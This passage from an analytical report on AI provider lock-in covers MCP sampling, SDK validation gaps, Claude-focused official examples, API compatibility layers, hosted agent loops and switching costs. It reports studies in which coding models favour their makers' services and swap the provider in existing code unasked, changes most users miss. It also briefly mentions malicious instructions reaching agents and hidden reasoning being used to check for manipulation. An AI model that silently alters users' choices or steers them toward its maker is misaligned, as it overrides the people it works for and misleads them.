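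Sampling still works during a notice period of at least twelve months. In the new version, a server makes a sampling request in its reply to a tool call, as it does with questions for the user. The Model Context Protocol's registry of deprecated features allows sampling to be removed from 28 July 2027, so on the planned schedule the earliest version that could drop it is the one due that September.

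The maintainers decided against turning sampling into an extension. They argued that many clients and servers already contained the three deprecated functions, and that changing how the SDKs handled them across several versions would cause errors. They did move Tasks out of the core in the same release, but Tasks was experimental and they were redesigning it anyway. A working group could still propose a sampling extension, but it would need support from hosts, and few offered sampling even when it was part of the core.

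## Do reference implementations and official examples steer developers to one provider?

MCP's official tutorial for building a server ends with testing it in Claude Desktop, an Anthropic product. The same server would run in other hosts, but the tutorial has to use some product for the test. Complaints about examples like this tend to combine three claims, each of which needs a different kind of evidence.

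- Influence: official code and examples shape what other developers build. Showing this takes a trait of the official code that turns up in other people's products, and a check that products built without that code lack it.
- Advantage: the influence brings the originator more users or money than it would otherwise have. Showing this takes a comparison between developers who saw different examples, because people who pick a Claude tutorial may have preferred Claude already.
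- Intent: the originator meant this to happen. Showing this takes evidence of how people made the decision, such as internal messages, or a choice that has no other sensible explanation.

For MCP, there is fairly good evidence that official material influences developers, but nobody has measured an advantage to Anthropic, and nothing public shows that Anthropic planned one. Researchers studying AI-written code have gone further and found models that favour their own makers' services, though the cause is unknown.

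### How gaps in the official libraries spread

About four in five MCP applications in the sample from Majeed and colleagues used an official SDK, so a check that the SDK omits may be missing from thousands of products. For *MCPGuard*, researchers at Tsinghua University and two other Chinese universities wrote a program that looks for such omissions and ran it on the official Python and TypeScript SDKs, using the November 2025 specification.

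1. It reads the machine-readable part of the specification, which contains 254 constraints on individual fields, and looks for each constraint in the SDK's own definitions. For example, a server that requests sampling can rate the importance of cost from 0 to 1. The Python SDK required a number but had no limits on its size.
2. It collects 485 rules that the specification states in ordinary English, finds the SDK functions that seem relevant to each, and asks OpenAI's GPT-5.5 three times whether the code omits the rule. One such rule allows a server to ask the user for input only in a form that the client supports. The program found a function that checked whether the client accepted such requests at all, but not which forms it accepted.
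3. It tests each suspected gap by running the SDK. When it entered a cost rating of 1001, the Python SDK accepted it.

The last stage confirmed only 5 of the 39 gaps that GPT-5.5 had suspected in the second stage, compared with 27 of the 44 suspected in the first. In one case that was ruled out, GPT-5.5 had reported a missing check, but a different part of the SDK rejected the forbidden request. The SDKs' developers reproduced all the confirmed gaps, 13 in the Python SDK and 19 in the TypeScript SDK. Most concerned formats, such as fields that should hold a valid web address but accept any text.

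Both SDKs had passed all 42 applicable checks in MCP's official conformance suite. The suite mostly sends correct messages to a running server and examines the replies, so it is unlikely to detect that the server also accepts incorrect ones. Another company's test suite also missed every gap.

The researchers then looked for the gaps in finished products. They chose 32 public servers written in TypeScript, from companies including Adobe, Google and Microsoft, and sent each a malformed website address and a malformed icon address in the opening exchange. All 32 accepted both. A third test used a malformed address for a resource, which a server has to look up. Of the 21 servers that offered this function, 15 rejected the address, five tried to find it and reported that it didn't exist, and one accepted it. Many of the companies therefore seem to have checked addresses only where a bad one would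 cause trouble.

This is good evidence that an SDK's behaviour spreads, because the library's code runs inside every server that uses it. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also tested servers built without an official SDK, since a developer who writes the protocol code by hand may not check an icon's address either.

The libraries also determine which clients can connect to a server. According to the current Model Context Protocol quickstart, a server built with the latest stable Java SDK uses the November 2025 version of the protocol, and a client that supports only the July 2026 version can't connect to it. In TypeScript, an older way of starting a server still compiles but serves only older clients. A developer who copies a 2025 tutorial could publish such a server without noticing.

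None of this favours a provider, since a server that accepts a malformed icon address accepts it from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini alike. A gap would help Anthropic only if Anthropic's hosts tolerated the resulting errors better than rival hosts did. For example, an SDK might let through a badly formed tool description that Claude Desktop ignored and another host rejected. A developer who tested only in Claude Desktop would publish the server, and users of the other host would blame that host. The researchers tested SDKs and servers but no hosts, so whether this happens is unknown. Some of the gaps may also have closed, because the researchers tested version 1.26.0 of the Python SDK and the quickstart now requires 2.0.0 or later.

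### Which products appear in the official examples

An example can favour a provider more directly by naming its product. The table counts the products named in MCP's own material. For the specification, it counts every model name in the example messages, including repeats, but not those in the explanatory text. For the tutorials and sample servers, it counts the hosts they give set-up instructions for, excluding editors needed only to change a configuration file.

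| Official material | Version | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling chapter of the specification | November 2024 | 4 model names, all Claude |
| Sampling chapter of the specification | July 2026 | 6 model names, all Claude |
| Server quickstart | Copy from January 2025 | 1 host, Claude Desktop |
| Server quickstart (Python, TypeScript and Java) | Current | 1 host, Claude Desktop |
| Guide to the sample servers | April 2026 | 3 sample configurations, all for Claude Desktop |
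| Web page about the sample servers | Current | 1 host, Claude |

The first Model Context Protocol specification and its July 2026 revision also mention one rival model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, outside the example messages. The only configuration file in the quickstart's three versions is claude_desktop_config.json. Other hosts do appear in places. Glama's copy of the instructions for the sample file server begins with Claude Desktop and continues with VS Code. The TypeScript quickstart also has developers check their server with the MCP Inspector, the project's own testing program, before they open Claude.

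Some third-party teaching material repeats these choices. Quarkus, a framework for Java programs, published a tutorial that deliberately uses the official weather example and shows the result in Claude. Muppet's *Quickstart*, for another set of MCP tools, is openly the same tutorial and keeps the Claude Desktop step. Microsoft's MCP course, in a copy on Mintlify, includes a sample request with "claude-3-sonnet" as the preferred model, although Microsoft sells competing assistants. Three cases are too few to show how often this happens.

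The model names could in principle bring Anthropic some revenue. If a developer copies the "claude-3-sonnet" line into the invoicing server, and a customer's host offers both Claude and GPT models, the $100 a month spent on the server's summaries could go to Anthropic instead of OpenAI. The total across all servers is probably small because few hosts ever supported sampling.

The tutorials may matter more, because they affect which application a developer installs and tests with. Moving the finished weather server to another host only takes copying a few lines of configuration, so the example itself barely makes switching harder. But a developer who keeps testing only in Claude Desktop could find it harder to switch later, once the server depends on how Claude handles long results or tool descriptions. Nobody has measured how many developers test this way.

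The early examples used Claude because Claude Desktop was the first host, which is also why Anthropic's launch post told developers to start there. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) describes MCP's original setting as one application, such as Claude Desktop, communicating with a program on the same computer. An early version of Model Context Protocol's *Quickstart* said that it used the desktop application for simplicity and that the protocol didn't yet work with web hosts.

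That explanation is weaker now that so many other hosts support MCP. The remaining focus on Claude looks more like neglect than promotion. The examples in the July 2026 specification use a model whose full name includes the date 7 March 2024, and a company trying to advertise Claude would presumably have picked a newer one. In April 2026, four months after Anthropic gave MCP away, the guide to Model Context Protocol's sample servers still ended with the words "Managed by Anthropic". The current page about those servers still has only one set-up heading, "Configuring with Claude". Developers see the same examples whether the cause is neglect or planning, and the maintainers could add other hosts with little effort.

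These counts can't show that Anthropic is unusual, because companies naturally use their own products to demonstrate the standards they create. A fair comparison would use the same rule to count the models in the official sample agents for Google's A2A. OpenAI's AGENTS.md has no place to name a host or a model, so the comparison would have to count the coding agents in its official instructions instead. Until someone makes those counts, we won't know how Anthropic compares with Google and OpenAI on this measure.

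### When the example comes from an AI model

Many developers now get sample code from an AI model instead of a tutorial. If the model's maker also sells the services the code needs, the model can steer developers to those services on each new project, much as an official example might.

In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) gave seven models programming tasks that need an outside service, such as sending email or recognising speech. Two models were from OpenAI and one each from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The researchers identified the provider in each answer from the names of software libraries, web addresses and other keywords. The models gave 20,026 answers to requests for new code that left the choice of service to them. Over 78.7% of the speech-recognition code used Google's services.

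The researchers measured how concentrated the choices were with the Gini index, which is 0 when a model uses all providers equally and approaches 1 when it uses one of many providers nearly every time. A model that picked one provider in 80 of 100 answers and four others in 5 answers each would score 0.6. The median across the models and tasks was 0.80.

Most of the models' preference for Google can't be favouritism towards their own maker. Only one of the seven models came from Google, yet DeepSeek's model used Google in 98.6% of its speech-recognition code. One likely cause is that models learn from public code that uses Google's services. But popularity doesn't explain everything, since Microsoft had 23% of the cloud market in the figures that Zhang and colleagues used, while only 2% of the models' code for cloud hosting ran on its service. Gemini preferred Google in 8 of the 15 kinds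 of task for which Google, Amazon and Microsoft all had a service. This isn't necessarily self-preference, because Llama, a model from Meta, also preferred Google to Amazon.

The models sometimes changed the provider in code that a developer had already written. Across 571,057 answers to requests such as fixing a bug or translating a program into Java, they replaced the service 2% of the time without being asked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so most often, at 3.9%. In a small study, 87% of participants didn't notice such a change. Telling the model to keep the named service lowered the average rate from about 30% to 10% on a set of prompts that included many known to cause replacements.

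All seven models are old, and the study could not separate a service's popularity from bias toward the model's maker. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) added a comparison that largely separates the two. It tested ten models from Google, OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Alibaba on 20 kinds of task for which several providers offer a similar service, along with three models from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, which have no known tie to any of the services. If a Google model chooses Google's service 60% of the time and the three unconnected models choose it 40% of the time, the Google model's bias is 20 percentage points. Popularity shared by all the models therefore does not raise the score.

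Six of the ten models showed a statistically significant bias towards their makers' services when answering single requests. The researchers counted Microsoft's services as OpenAI's because the two companies are partners. The bias grew when the models worked as agents and wrote a ten-file project in several steps. The table shows the three largest effects.

| Model | Bias in a single request | Bias as an agent |
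|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 18.8 points | 39.2 points |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | 12.2 points | 30.8 points |
| GPT-5.4 Mini (OpenAI) | 7.9 points | 18.2 points |

The last four files in each project did jobs that didn't depend on the provider used in the first. In a project for passing messages between programs, for instance, a later file might translate text. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google in the first file, it also used Google in the later files 90.3% of the time. This makes it harder to leave Google. If replacing a provider takes a day per file, a developer who uses Google's services in five files needs five days to switch instead of one.

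An agent might plan a whole project around one provider, so Catal and colleagues varied the code it started with. They gave three models a finished first file that used a particular provider. The models mostly kept using that provider in later files, and did so 28 points more often when it was their own maker. The difference was 20 points when the prompt only named the provider. So the example an agent starts with affects what it builds, and the effect is stronger when the example uses its own maker's services.

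The results don't establish intent or deliberate self-preference, as Catal and colleagues themselves caution. Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured Google less than the unconnected models did in single requests, then favoured it by 16.3 points as an agent. That would be odd if Google had trained its models to favour its cloud services. Google's training data may simply contain more good examples of Google's code. Catal and colleagues tested no Claude models, so their results don't show whether Anthropic's models behave the same way.

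Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026) put open-ended questions such as "What tool should I use?" to Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in five sample projects and collected 1,452 answers. Each agent was far more likely than the other to recommend a product that its own maker had bought.

- Anthropic bought Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, in December 2025. Claude Code recommended it in 63% of answers and Codex in 13%.
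- OpenAI bought Statsig, a service for testing new features on some of a product's users. Codex recommended it in 27% of answers, and Claude Code never made it the first choice, although it mentioned Statsig in 28%.

The samples are small. The Bun figures are about 19 answers out of 30 against 4 out of 30, counting three runs of each question. Gaps of similar size also appeared for products that neither company owns. Codex recommended Cloudflare Workers, a hosting service, in 49% of answers against Claude Code's 9%, and Claude Code recommended Twilio, a messaging service, in 59% against Codex's 25%. Pinggy's *what ai coding agents pick for your stack* reports another difference between agents, from a study by the company Armature. Claude Code wrote its own solution instead of choosing a vendor in 19% of cases, against 10% for Codex and Cursor.

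Some of the agents' choices evidently have nothing to do with ownership, and Amplifying calls its results correlational. Anthropic could even have bought Bun partly because its engineers and models already used it. Asking a Claude model from before the purchase the same questions would help settle this. Amplifying and Armature both sell services to companies that want agents to choose their products, so they have a reason to present these differences as important.

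An agent's default may matter most for hosting. In October, Amplifying (2026) gave the same request for an app to two personal agents, OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse. Dots published its app through ChatGPT Sites, OpenAI's own service, while Muse built its apps locally and tried to open a temporary public connection to them. One request can't show how often agents do this, but an app hosted on the agent provider's own platform has to move if the app's owner changes provider.

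### An experiment on the tutorial

A causal study is missing. Counting how often a tutorial names Claude doesn't show whether developers would have built with another provider after reading a different tutorial. Randomly assigning developers to different versions of a tutorial would show this, because it would spread existing Claude customers roughly evenly among the versions.

The Agentic AI Foundation could run the experiment on the MCP quickstart.

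1. It writes four versions that differ only in the final step, where the reader tests the server. Three use command-line agents, so that the products are of the same kind: Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The fourth uses only the MCP Inspector.
2. The website shows each new visitor one version at random, and the same version on later visits. Visitors can agree to let researchers follow the servers they publish.
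3. After 90 days, the researchers record which hosts each server's instructions cover, how many of the hosts it works in when they test it, and which company's models its code uses.
4. They compare each version that names a company's agent with the neutral version.

Suppose 50% of the servers from the neutral version have instructions for Claude, compared with 60% of those from the Claude version. An experiment would need about 385 published servers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. If one visitor in ten publishes a server, that means about 7,700 visitors in total. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about four times as many.

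If the Claude version and the other two companies' versions each raise support for the agent they name by about 10 points, the advantage comes from being the example, and an originator gets it by writing the tutorial. If only the Claude version has an effect, something about Claude Code itself is probably responsible. If no version has an effect, complaints about the tutorial are much weaker.

The experiment would probably understate the effect of the official examples, because developers would still find copies of the current tutorial elsewhere. Colleagues also share links, so assigning whole companies to one version would work better than assigning individuals, though it would require more visitors.

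A growing share of the tutorial's readers may be coding agents, which researchers can test within days. They could give each agent one of the four versions of the tutorial, ask it to build and document a server, and repeat this a few thousand times. Catal and colleagues ran a similar test with supplied files, but they varied the cloud services, not the hosts. A new test should include Claude and models from companies that make none of the hosts.

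Neither experiment would show what Anthropic intended when its engineers wrote the first tutorial. But if the results showed a large advantage and the tutorial's current maintainers still kept Claude as the only host, neglect would no longer be a good explanation.

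## How far can software built on one company's model API run on another's?

MCP doesn't cover the API through which a program sends text to a model, so each provider designs its own. For simple requests, a developer can often switch providers in minutes, because most providers accept a format that OpenAI introduced in 2023. Switching takes more work if the program relies on a provider's built-in tools, conversations stored with that provider, or instructions written for one model.

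### How Chat Completions became a standard

OpenAI opened its Chat Completions API to developers in March 2023. Before that, a program sent the model a piece of text and the model continued it. In the new format, the program sends a list of messages, each labelled with a role such as "system" (the developer's instructions), "user" or "assistant", and the model writes the next message. OpenAI built the interface in a single weekend, according to Coffey and Mital (2025) in *Why we built the Responses API*.

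No standards body approved the request format. Rivals copied it because developers already had programs and libraries that used it. Customers could then try a rival's model by changing the web address, access key and model name. In Katz and Shapiro's terms, a compatible interface like this is an adapter, which a small company can build without the market leader's consent. The makers of vLLM and Ollama, programs that run open models on a customer's own computers, copied the format for much the same reason.

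The format is also easy to copy because each request contains the whole conversation so far. Any company's server can answer a request without having stored the earlier messages, so a developer can send one question to OpenAI and the next to a competitor. The copies still differ slightly from one another.

### What a compatibility layer changes

A compatibility layer accepts requests in another company's format and translates them. Anthropic runs one for programs written with OpenAI's library and says it is for testing Claude. The table lists some of the differences described in Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*.

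| What the program sends | What Anthropic's layer does |
|---|---|
| A demand that tool inputs follow their format exactly ("strict") | Ignores it |
| A request for a reply in any valid JSON | Rejects it; the program must supply a detailed schema |
| A setting for how hard the model should think ("reasoning_effort") | Ignores it |
| A low "temperature", which makes replies less random | Rejects any value below 1 on Claude 4.7 and later models |
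| An order to call a particular tool | Rejects it on the newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 |
| New instructions halfway through a conversation | Moves them to the beginning |
| An audio recording or a file | Rejects it |

The layer also lacks prompt caching, in which a provider stores text the model has already processed and charges less to reuse it. Suppose an agent has 20,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions and calls the model 15 times to finish a job. Without caching, the customer pays for 300,000 tokens of this text. If stored text costs a tenth of the normal price, the customer pays the equivalent of 48,000. An agent tested through the layer could therefore look several times more expensive than it would be on Anthropic's own API.

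Ignored settings are more dangerous than rejected requests because the program keeps running, whereas a rejection alerts the developer at once. If the invoicing company relies on "strict" to ensure that an amount is always a number, its program might work for weeks on Claude and then receive "about 1,200" from the model. Anthropic documents this behavior, and its native API guarantees the format of tool inputs, so the developer can solve the problem by rewriting that part of the program to use it.

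Google offers a similar layer, but it treats the same settings differently. According to Google Cloud's *Using OpenAI libraries with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the layer converts "reasoning_effort" into a token budget of 1,024 for low, 8,192 for medium and 24,576 for high. A program that asks for high effort therefore gets a budget of 24,576 tokens from Gemini on that platform, and no change from Claude. Google Cloud also expects developers to describe a tool's inputs in a different notation from OpenAI's, and it doesn't support fully recursive schemas, in which a part of the format contains itself (like a folder within a folder).

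Google's *OpenAI compatibility* tells developers to put Gemini-only features in a field called "extra_body", which lets a program send settings that OpenAI's library doesn't include. A request that uses this field is in OpenAI's format but works only with Google. Documented settings can also fail. In *OpenAI-compat API rejects reasoning_effort="minimal" for Gemini 3 Flash*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reported that the compatibility layer rejected a setting that Google's table listed as supported.

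None of these compatibility layers replaces tools that run on a provider's servers. The tool fields in Anthropic's layer describe only functions that the developer's program runs, so a developer who used OpenAI's built-in web search would have to find a search service or move to Anthropic's own API.

### Running other models in Claude Code

Other companies now also copy Anthropic's API format, mostly because of Claude Code. In 2025 the Chinese companies Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek each opened an endpoint (a web address that accepts requests) for requests in this format. A user who gives Claude Code one of these addresses and a key from the same company can run the tool on that company's model.

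Making its model work with Claude Code is a cheap way for a challenger to enter the market, since it doesn't need to build a coding agent or persuade anyone to learn a new one. Users keep their Claude Code commands, files and habits and change only the model. In this case, Anthropic's own product makes it easier to leave Anthropic's model, while critics of originators usually expect such products to make leaving harder.

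The match is incomplete, as is Anthropic's copy of OpenAI's format. Modular's *Anthropic compatible API*, part of a handbook on running AI models, warns that many open models don't accept images or documents, and that endpoints may ignore or reject caching, extended thinking and some tool options. It recommends these endpoints mainly to people whose software already uses Anthropic's format. Anthropic controls both the format and Claude Code, so new Claude Code features may depend on fields that other endpoints don't yet support.

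### The agent loop moves to the provider

With Chat Completions, the developer's program runs the agent loop and has to resend the whole conversation with every tool result. In March 2025, OpenAI released the Responses API, which can run the loop on OpenAI's servers. It came with built-in web search, file search and computer use, and only computer use needed the developer's own machine, according to Asimov's Addendum. Two months later, OpenAI added image generation, a tool for running code and support for outside MCP servers, according to its *New tools and features in the Responses API* (2025).

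Google followed with the Interactions API, which became generally available in June 2026. According to Google's *Interactions API*, the older interface is "legacy" and new models, tools and agent features will launch on the new one. Google still fully supports the older interface, but developers who stay on it will miss more of these additions over time.

Anthropic kept its basic API, in which the developer runs the agent loop, and added a separate service, Claude Managed Agents, which is still in beta. According to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*, the service provides the loop, built-in tools for running commands, editing files and searching the web, and connections to MCP servers. OpenAI has a comparable service, the Agents API, in which OpenAI runs the agent software from Codex and saves each session's progress. Developers who want to keep the loop in their own application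 can use OpenAI's Agents SDK instead.

### One request, step by step

Suppose the invoicing company has built its own assistant on the Responses API. An accountant has already asked which of Harper's bills are unpaid, and now asks whether Harper has been in the news for money trouble and whether the bills are still open. The developer has allowed the assistant to call the invoicing server without asking for approval each time.

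1. The program sends OpenAI the new question, the ID of the previous response, and a list of tools containing the built-in web search and the address of the invoicing server.
2. OpenAI's servers use the ID to load the earlier conversation, including the model's hidden reasoning.
3. OpenAI's servers act as an MCP client and get the list of tools from the invoicing server.
4. The model asks for a web search. OpenAI runs it on its own systems and gives the model the results.
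5. The model asks for "search_invoices". OpenAI's servers send a "tools/call" message across the internet to the invoicing company, which replies with the current list.
6. The model writes its answer. OpenAI stores the exchange under a new ID and returns the answer along with a record of both tool calls.

The program made one request. With Chat Completions it would have made three, one to ask the question and one after each tool result, and the company would have needed its own search service. The table shows what happens to each part if the company moves to another provider.

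| Part of the request | With another provider |
|---|---|
| The question and the developer's instructions | Carry over |
| The invoicing tool | Carries over if the provider's servers can connect to outside MCP servers |
| The earlier conversation | Carries over if the developer kept a copy, because the ID works only at OpenAI |
| Built-in web search | The new provider's search replaces it, with its own results, price and record format |
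| Hidden reasoning | Lost |

Google says Gemini 3 models can't yet use remote MCP servers through its Interactions API. To use the invoicing tool with these models, the developer would have to run that part of the loop in the company's own program, even though the server and the protocol are both open.

Stored conversations are the easiest of the difficult parts to keep portable. Developers can save each question and answer as it passes through their program, and those who need long records have to do this anyway, because Google deletes stored interactions after 55 days for paying customers and after one day for others. Google's stored conversations leave out the tool list and system instructions, so the developer's program already keeps these and sends them with every request.

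Hidden reasoning can't be usefully moved to another company's model. Before answering, a reasoning model writes notes to itself about how to approach the task. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* explains that users see only summaries of these notes. Customers who don't want OpenAI to store anything can receive the notes in encrypted form and send them back with the next request, but only OpenAI can read them. If a developer moves a half-finished job to another company's model, the new model receives a record of what the first one did but not its reasons. This mostly affects agents that work on one task for hours or days, since a new conversation has no earlier reasoning to lose.

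Hidden reasoning also limits how developers can write their own agent loops. Agent programs often delete old tool results to save space. OpenAI's *Deployment checklist* warns that with GPT-6.2 models, the Responses API can drop saved reasoning that comes after an edit to earlier history. The model may then repeat work and give worse answers. OpenAI advises shortening a long result before first sending it. Developers may therefore have to redesign software that trims its history later, even if it worked well with another model.

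### Why built-in tools can be faster

In the example, the web search stayed inside OpenAI's systems, while the invoice search went to another company's server and back. Asimov's Addendum argues that this difference could lead developers to prefer the providers' own tools, but it gives no timings. If an outside call spent 100 milliseconds in transit and an internal one 5, ten outside calls would add 1 second of transit time, compared with 0.05 seconds for ten internal ones. The difference would be noticeable in a chat, but it may hardly matter in a long job, because a model often spends several seconds writing between calls.

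Outside tools are slower because they run far from the hosted agent, which MCP doesn't require. Asimov's Addendum proposes that providers let developers run MCP servers on the same infrastructure as the agent, which would make outside tools nearly as fast as built-in ones.

In May 2026 Anthropic let customers run an agent's tools on machines they control, while the agent's loop stays with Anthropic (*New in Claude Managed Agents*). This keeps files and code inside the customer's company, but the customer is no freer to change models, because Anthropic still decides how the loop works.

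### The providers' reasons for running the loop

OpenAI and Google say that storing the conversation means sending less data. VentureBeat describes agents that send megabytes of history back and forth with every request. If a job starts with 20,000 tokens and makes ten tool calls, each adding 2,000, a program that resends everything each time sends 330,000 tokens, or roughly 1.3 megabytes of text. With a stored conversation, it sends 40,000 tokens, or 160 kilobytes. The saving is about the size of one photograph, and the model still has to take the whole history into account on every call.

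Better caching saves more money. In OpenAI's official post, Coffey and Mital report 40–80% better cache use with Responses than with Chat Completions in internal tests. In posts quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI leader admits way too much confusion about Responses API posts thread*, Mital wrote that cache rates on some workloads jumped "from 40-80%". If that means a rise from 40% to 80%, the rate doubled, a larger gain than the official post reports. Both figures come from workloads that OpenAI chose.

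The software engineer Sean Goedecke disputes the argument from caching, pointing out that a provider can cache the beginning of a conversation just as easily when the developer resends it. He concludes that OpenAI's real reason for Responses is to keep its models' reasoning secret. Google's documentation partly supports his point about caching. Google's caching works with or without stored conversations, although the company says that storing them makes caching more efficient. Goedecke also wrote that Claude's API returned reasoning word for word, but Anthropic's current documentation describes summaries, so OpenAI is no longer the exception he described.

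OpenAI is fairly open about why it hides its models' raw reasoning. Coffey and Mital write that the reasoning can contain errors and harmful content that wouldn't appear in a final answer, and that showing it "opens up competitive risks" for the company, presumably because rivals could train their own models on it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave a safety reason in 2024. He wrote that hidden reasoning could help the company check whether a model is trying to manipulate its users, provided that OpenAI doesn't train the model to make its reasoning look acceptable. Without that training, the reasoning may be unfit to show to customers. These arguments would justify hiding the reasoning even if OpenAI had no interest in keeping customers, but the effect on a customer who wants to leave in the middle of a job is the same.

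Anthropic's case for hosting the agent loop is about running agents safely and quickly. Its *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (Gagan Bhat and Isabella He, 2026) describes agents that ran in the same container as the code they wrote, where a malicious instruction could expose the customer's passwords. Managed Agents keeps the passwords elsewhere. It also lets Claude start thinking before the container is ready, which cut the wait for the first word of a reply by about 60% in the typical case and by over 90% in the slowest cases. That gain comes from not waiting for the container to start, so it isn't evidence about whether built-in tools work better than outside ones.

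Customers give up some control over their data for this convenience. Managed Agents stores the conversation history, files and outputs on Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic doesn't offer it with zero data retention or with the agreement that American health-care companies need to process patient records. A hospital would have to run its own agent loop, which would also leave it freer to change models.

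### A shared version of the Responses API

In January 2026, OpenAI and several partners published Open Responses, a specification that lets other companies offer the same interface as the Responses API. Its website lists twelve supporters, including Amazon's cloud business, Databricks, Hugging Face, Nvidia and the makers of Ollama and vLLM, but not Anthropic or Google. Another supporter, OpenRouter, resells access to models from many companies. In *Open Responses*, Willison (2026) expected OpenRouter's support alone to make almost every existing model available through the format. A developer who uses Claude this way still depends on translation between API formats, much as with the compatibility layers.

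Open Responses' *Specification* divides tools into two groups. Externally hosted tools, such as a developer's functions or an MCP server, run outside the provider's systems, and the specification covers how a model calls them. Internally hosted tools, such as OpenAI's file search, run on the provider's systems. The specification leaves their workings to the provider but requires the provider's name as a prefix, as in "openai:web_search_call". It also asks for a record of every call, with the model's request, the call's status and the result. It advises developers to treat any conversation containing such a record as tied to that provider.

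The specification handles hidden reasoning in the same way. A provider may show the reasoning, summarise it or encrypt it in its own format, and the developer's program has to pass the encrypted version along unread. A server must also be able to continue a conversation from an ID, but no rule lets one company's server load a conversation that another company stored. Open Responses therefore standardises the parts of the accountant's request that were already easy to move. Its naming rule does help developers see where a program depends on one company, because they can search saved conversations for provider names.

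Tests exist for companies that offer the interface, but Willison noted that none existed for programs that call it. He would have preferred a specification of Chat Completions, which far more products had copied, but accepted that Responses suits newer models better because its design allows for reasoning.

The format's origin could give OpenAI an advantage. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants its API format to become the industry standard* points out that if it becomes the default, competitors will have to adapt to OpenAI's approach. OpenAI gave the project to the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) in October. Open Responses' *Technical Charter* (2026) gives technical decisions to a steering committee in which each member has one vote, but it still defines the mission as building on OpenAI's API.

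A bigger practical problem is keeping the standard up to date with OpenAI's changes. Open Responses' *Changelog* (2026) lists only two versions. The April version added a faster connection type and a way to shorten long conversations. OpenAI's rule about dropping reasoning after an edit applies to models released in November, so a program written to the April specification has no standard way to detect when reasoning has been dropped.

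### Why identical requests give different results

Even if every provider accepted the same requests, their models would respond differently. Each provider trains its models on millions of examples of tool use in a particular form. OpenAI trains its coding models to change files with a tool called apply_patch, which takes a list of the lines to remove and add. Anthropic trains Claude models to use a tool that replaces one exact passage of text with another. Either company's models can use the other's tool if a developer describes it, but they have had less training with it and may make more mistakes.

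Prompts can also be hard to move between models. Developers adjust them by trial and error until one model behaves well, and those adjustments can be useless or harmful with another. Anthropic warns users of its OpenAI compatibility layer that a prompt they have worked on extensively is probably tuned to OpenAI's models, and suggests rewriting it for Claude.

The API used to reach a model can affect how well it performs. OpenAI tested GPT-5 through its Chat Completions and Responses APIs on TAUBench, a benchmark in which a model acts as a customer service agent and uses tools to handle requests. GPT-5 scored 5% better through Responses, and Coffey and Mital attribute the whole gain to the reasoning that Responses keeps between steps. Differences in training can't explain the gain because both tests used the same model.

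Mital told developers that they lose performance if they reach GPT-5 through LiteLLM, a library that gives many providers' models a common interface, or through agent software built around Chat Completions. The 5% figure is a rough estimate of that loss, but Coffey and Mital don't say whether it is relative or in percentage points. For an agent that completes 600 of 1,000 tasks, a 5% improvement would mean 630 tasks in the first case and 650 in the second. The figure comes from one company's test of one model on one benchmark. It also measures a change of interface within OpenAI, so moving the same agent to Claude or Gemini could reduce performance by more or less.

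Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to rush its work as it neared the end of its context window, so its engineers changed their agent software to clear the context and start again at intervals. When they moved to Claude Opus 4.5, which didn't rush, the resets became wasted effort. Bhat and He give no figures for that waste, but the case shows that software can be badly matched to a new model even when the provider, the API and the engineers stay the same.

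Customers who change provider therefore do some work that an upgrade would have required anyway. If adapting an agent to a new model takes 10 days when the model comes from the current provider and 25 days when it comes from a rival, switching during an upgrade adds only 15 days of work, so the best time to switch is when an upgrade is due.

Anthropic argues that most companies gain nothing by maintaining agent software themselves, and that with its hosted loop, Managed Agents, a customer can adopt a new Claude model and rerun its tests without changing anything else. If that works, the customer is better off every year it stays, because an upgrade takes perhaps one day instead of ten. But the customer no longer has agent software of its own to adapt, so moving to a rival still takes 25 days or more, and the extra work of switching rises from 15 days to at least 24.

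## What does it cost to move a working agent, and how often do customers switch?

An agent that has worked for a year depends on much more than a model and some MCP servers. The invoicing company's agent would also rely on written instructions, saved procedures, permission settings, past conversations and notes on how the staff like things done. The cost of moving it depends on how much of this material another company's product can use.

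| What the agent accumulates | Shared format | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | AGENTS.md | Codex, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and goose, among others; Claude Code by default only if a project has no CLAUDE.md |
| Skills (saved procedures) | Agent Skills | Several products, which look in different folders and add fields of their own |
| Plugins (packages of add-ons) | Agent Plugins | OpenAI, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Notion endorse it |
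| Documents | Ordinary files, or an MCP server that supplies them | Most products |
| Tool permissions | None in wide use | Each product has its own settings |
| Conversation history | None in wide use | Each product keeps its own |
| Memory | None in wide use | Each product keeps its own; Claude Code's is a folder of text files |
| Test results | None in wide use | The customer usually holds the test cases |

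### Instructions

Most coding agents read a text file of standing instructions at the start of each session, such as how to run a project's tests. *AGENTS.md as an Open Standard* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that by mid-2025 every major tool had its own version of this file. Codex read AGENTS.md, Claude Code read CLAUDE.md, Gemini CLI read GEMINI.md, and Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Windsurf each had their own. Teams that used several tools kept several files that were about 80% the same, and the copies drifted apart.

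AGENTS.md became the shared format for coding agents' instruction files. According to its website, it grew out of work by the teams behind OpenAI's Codex, Google's Jules, Cursor, Amp and Factory. The format has no required fields, so a tool can support it by giving the file's text to the model. OpenAI contributed it to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, and the foundation's *AGENTS.md* page counts 119 organisations that have worked on it since. API Evangelist's *AGENTS.md* also lists Devin, Windsurf and goose as supporters. Google's Gemini CLI can use the file only after the user changes a setting.

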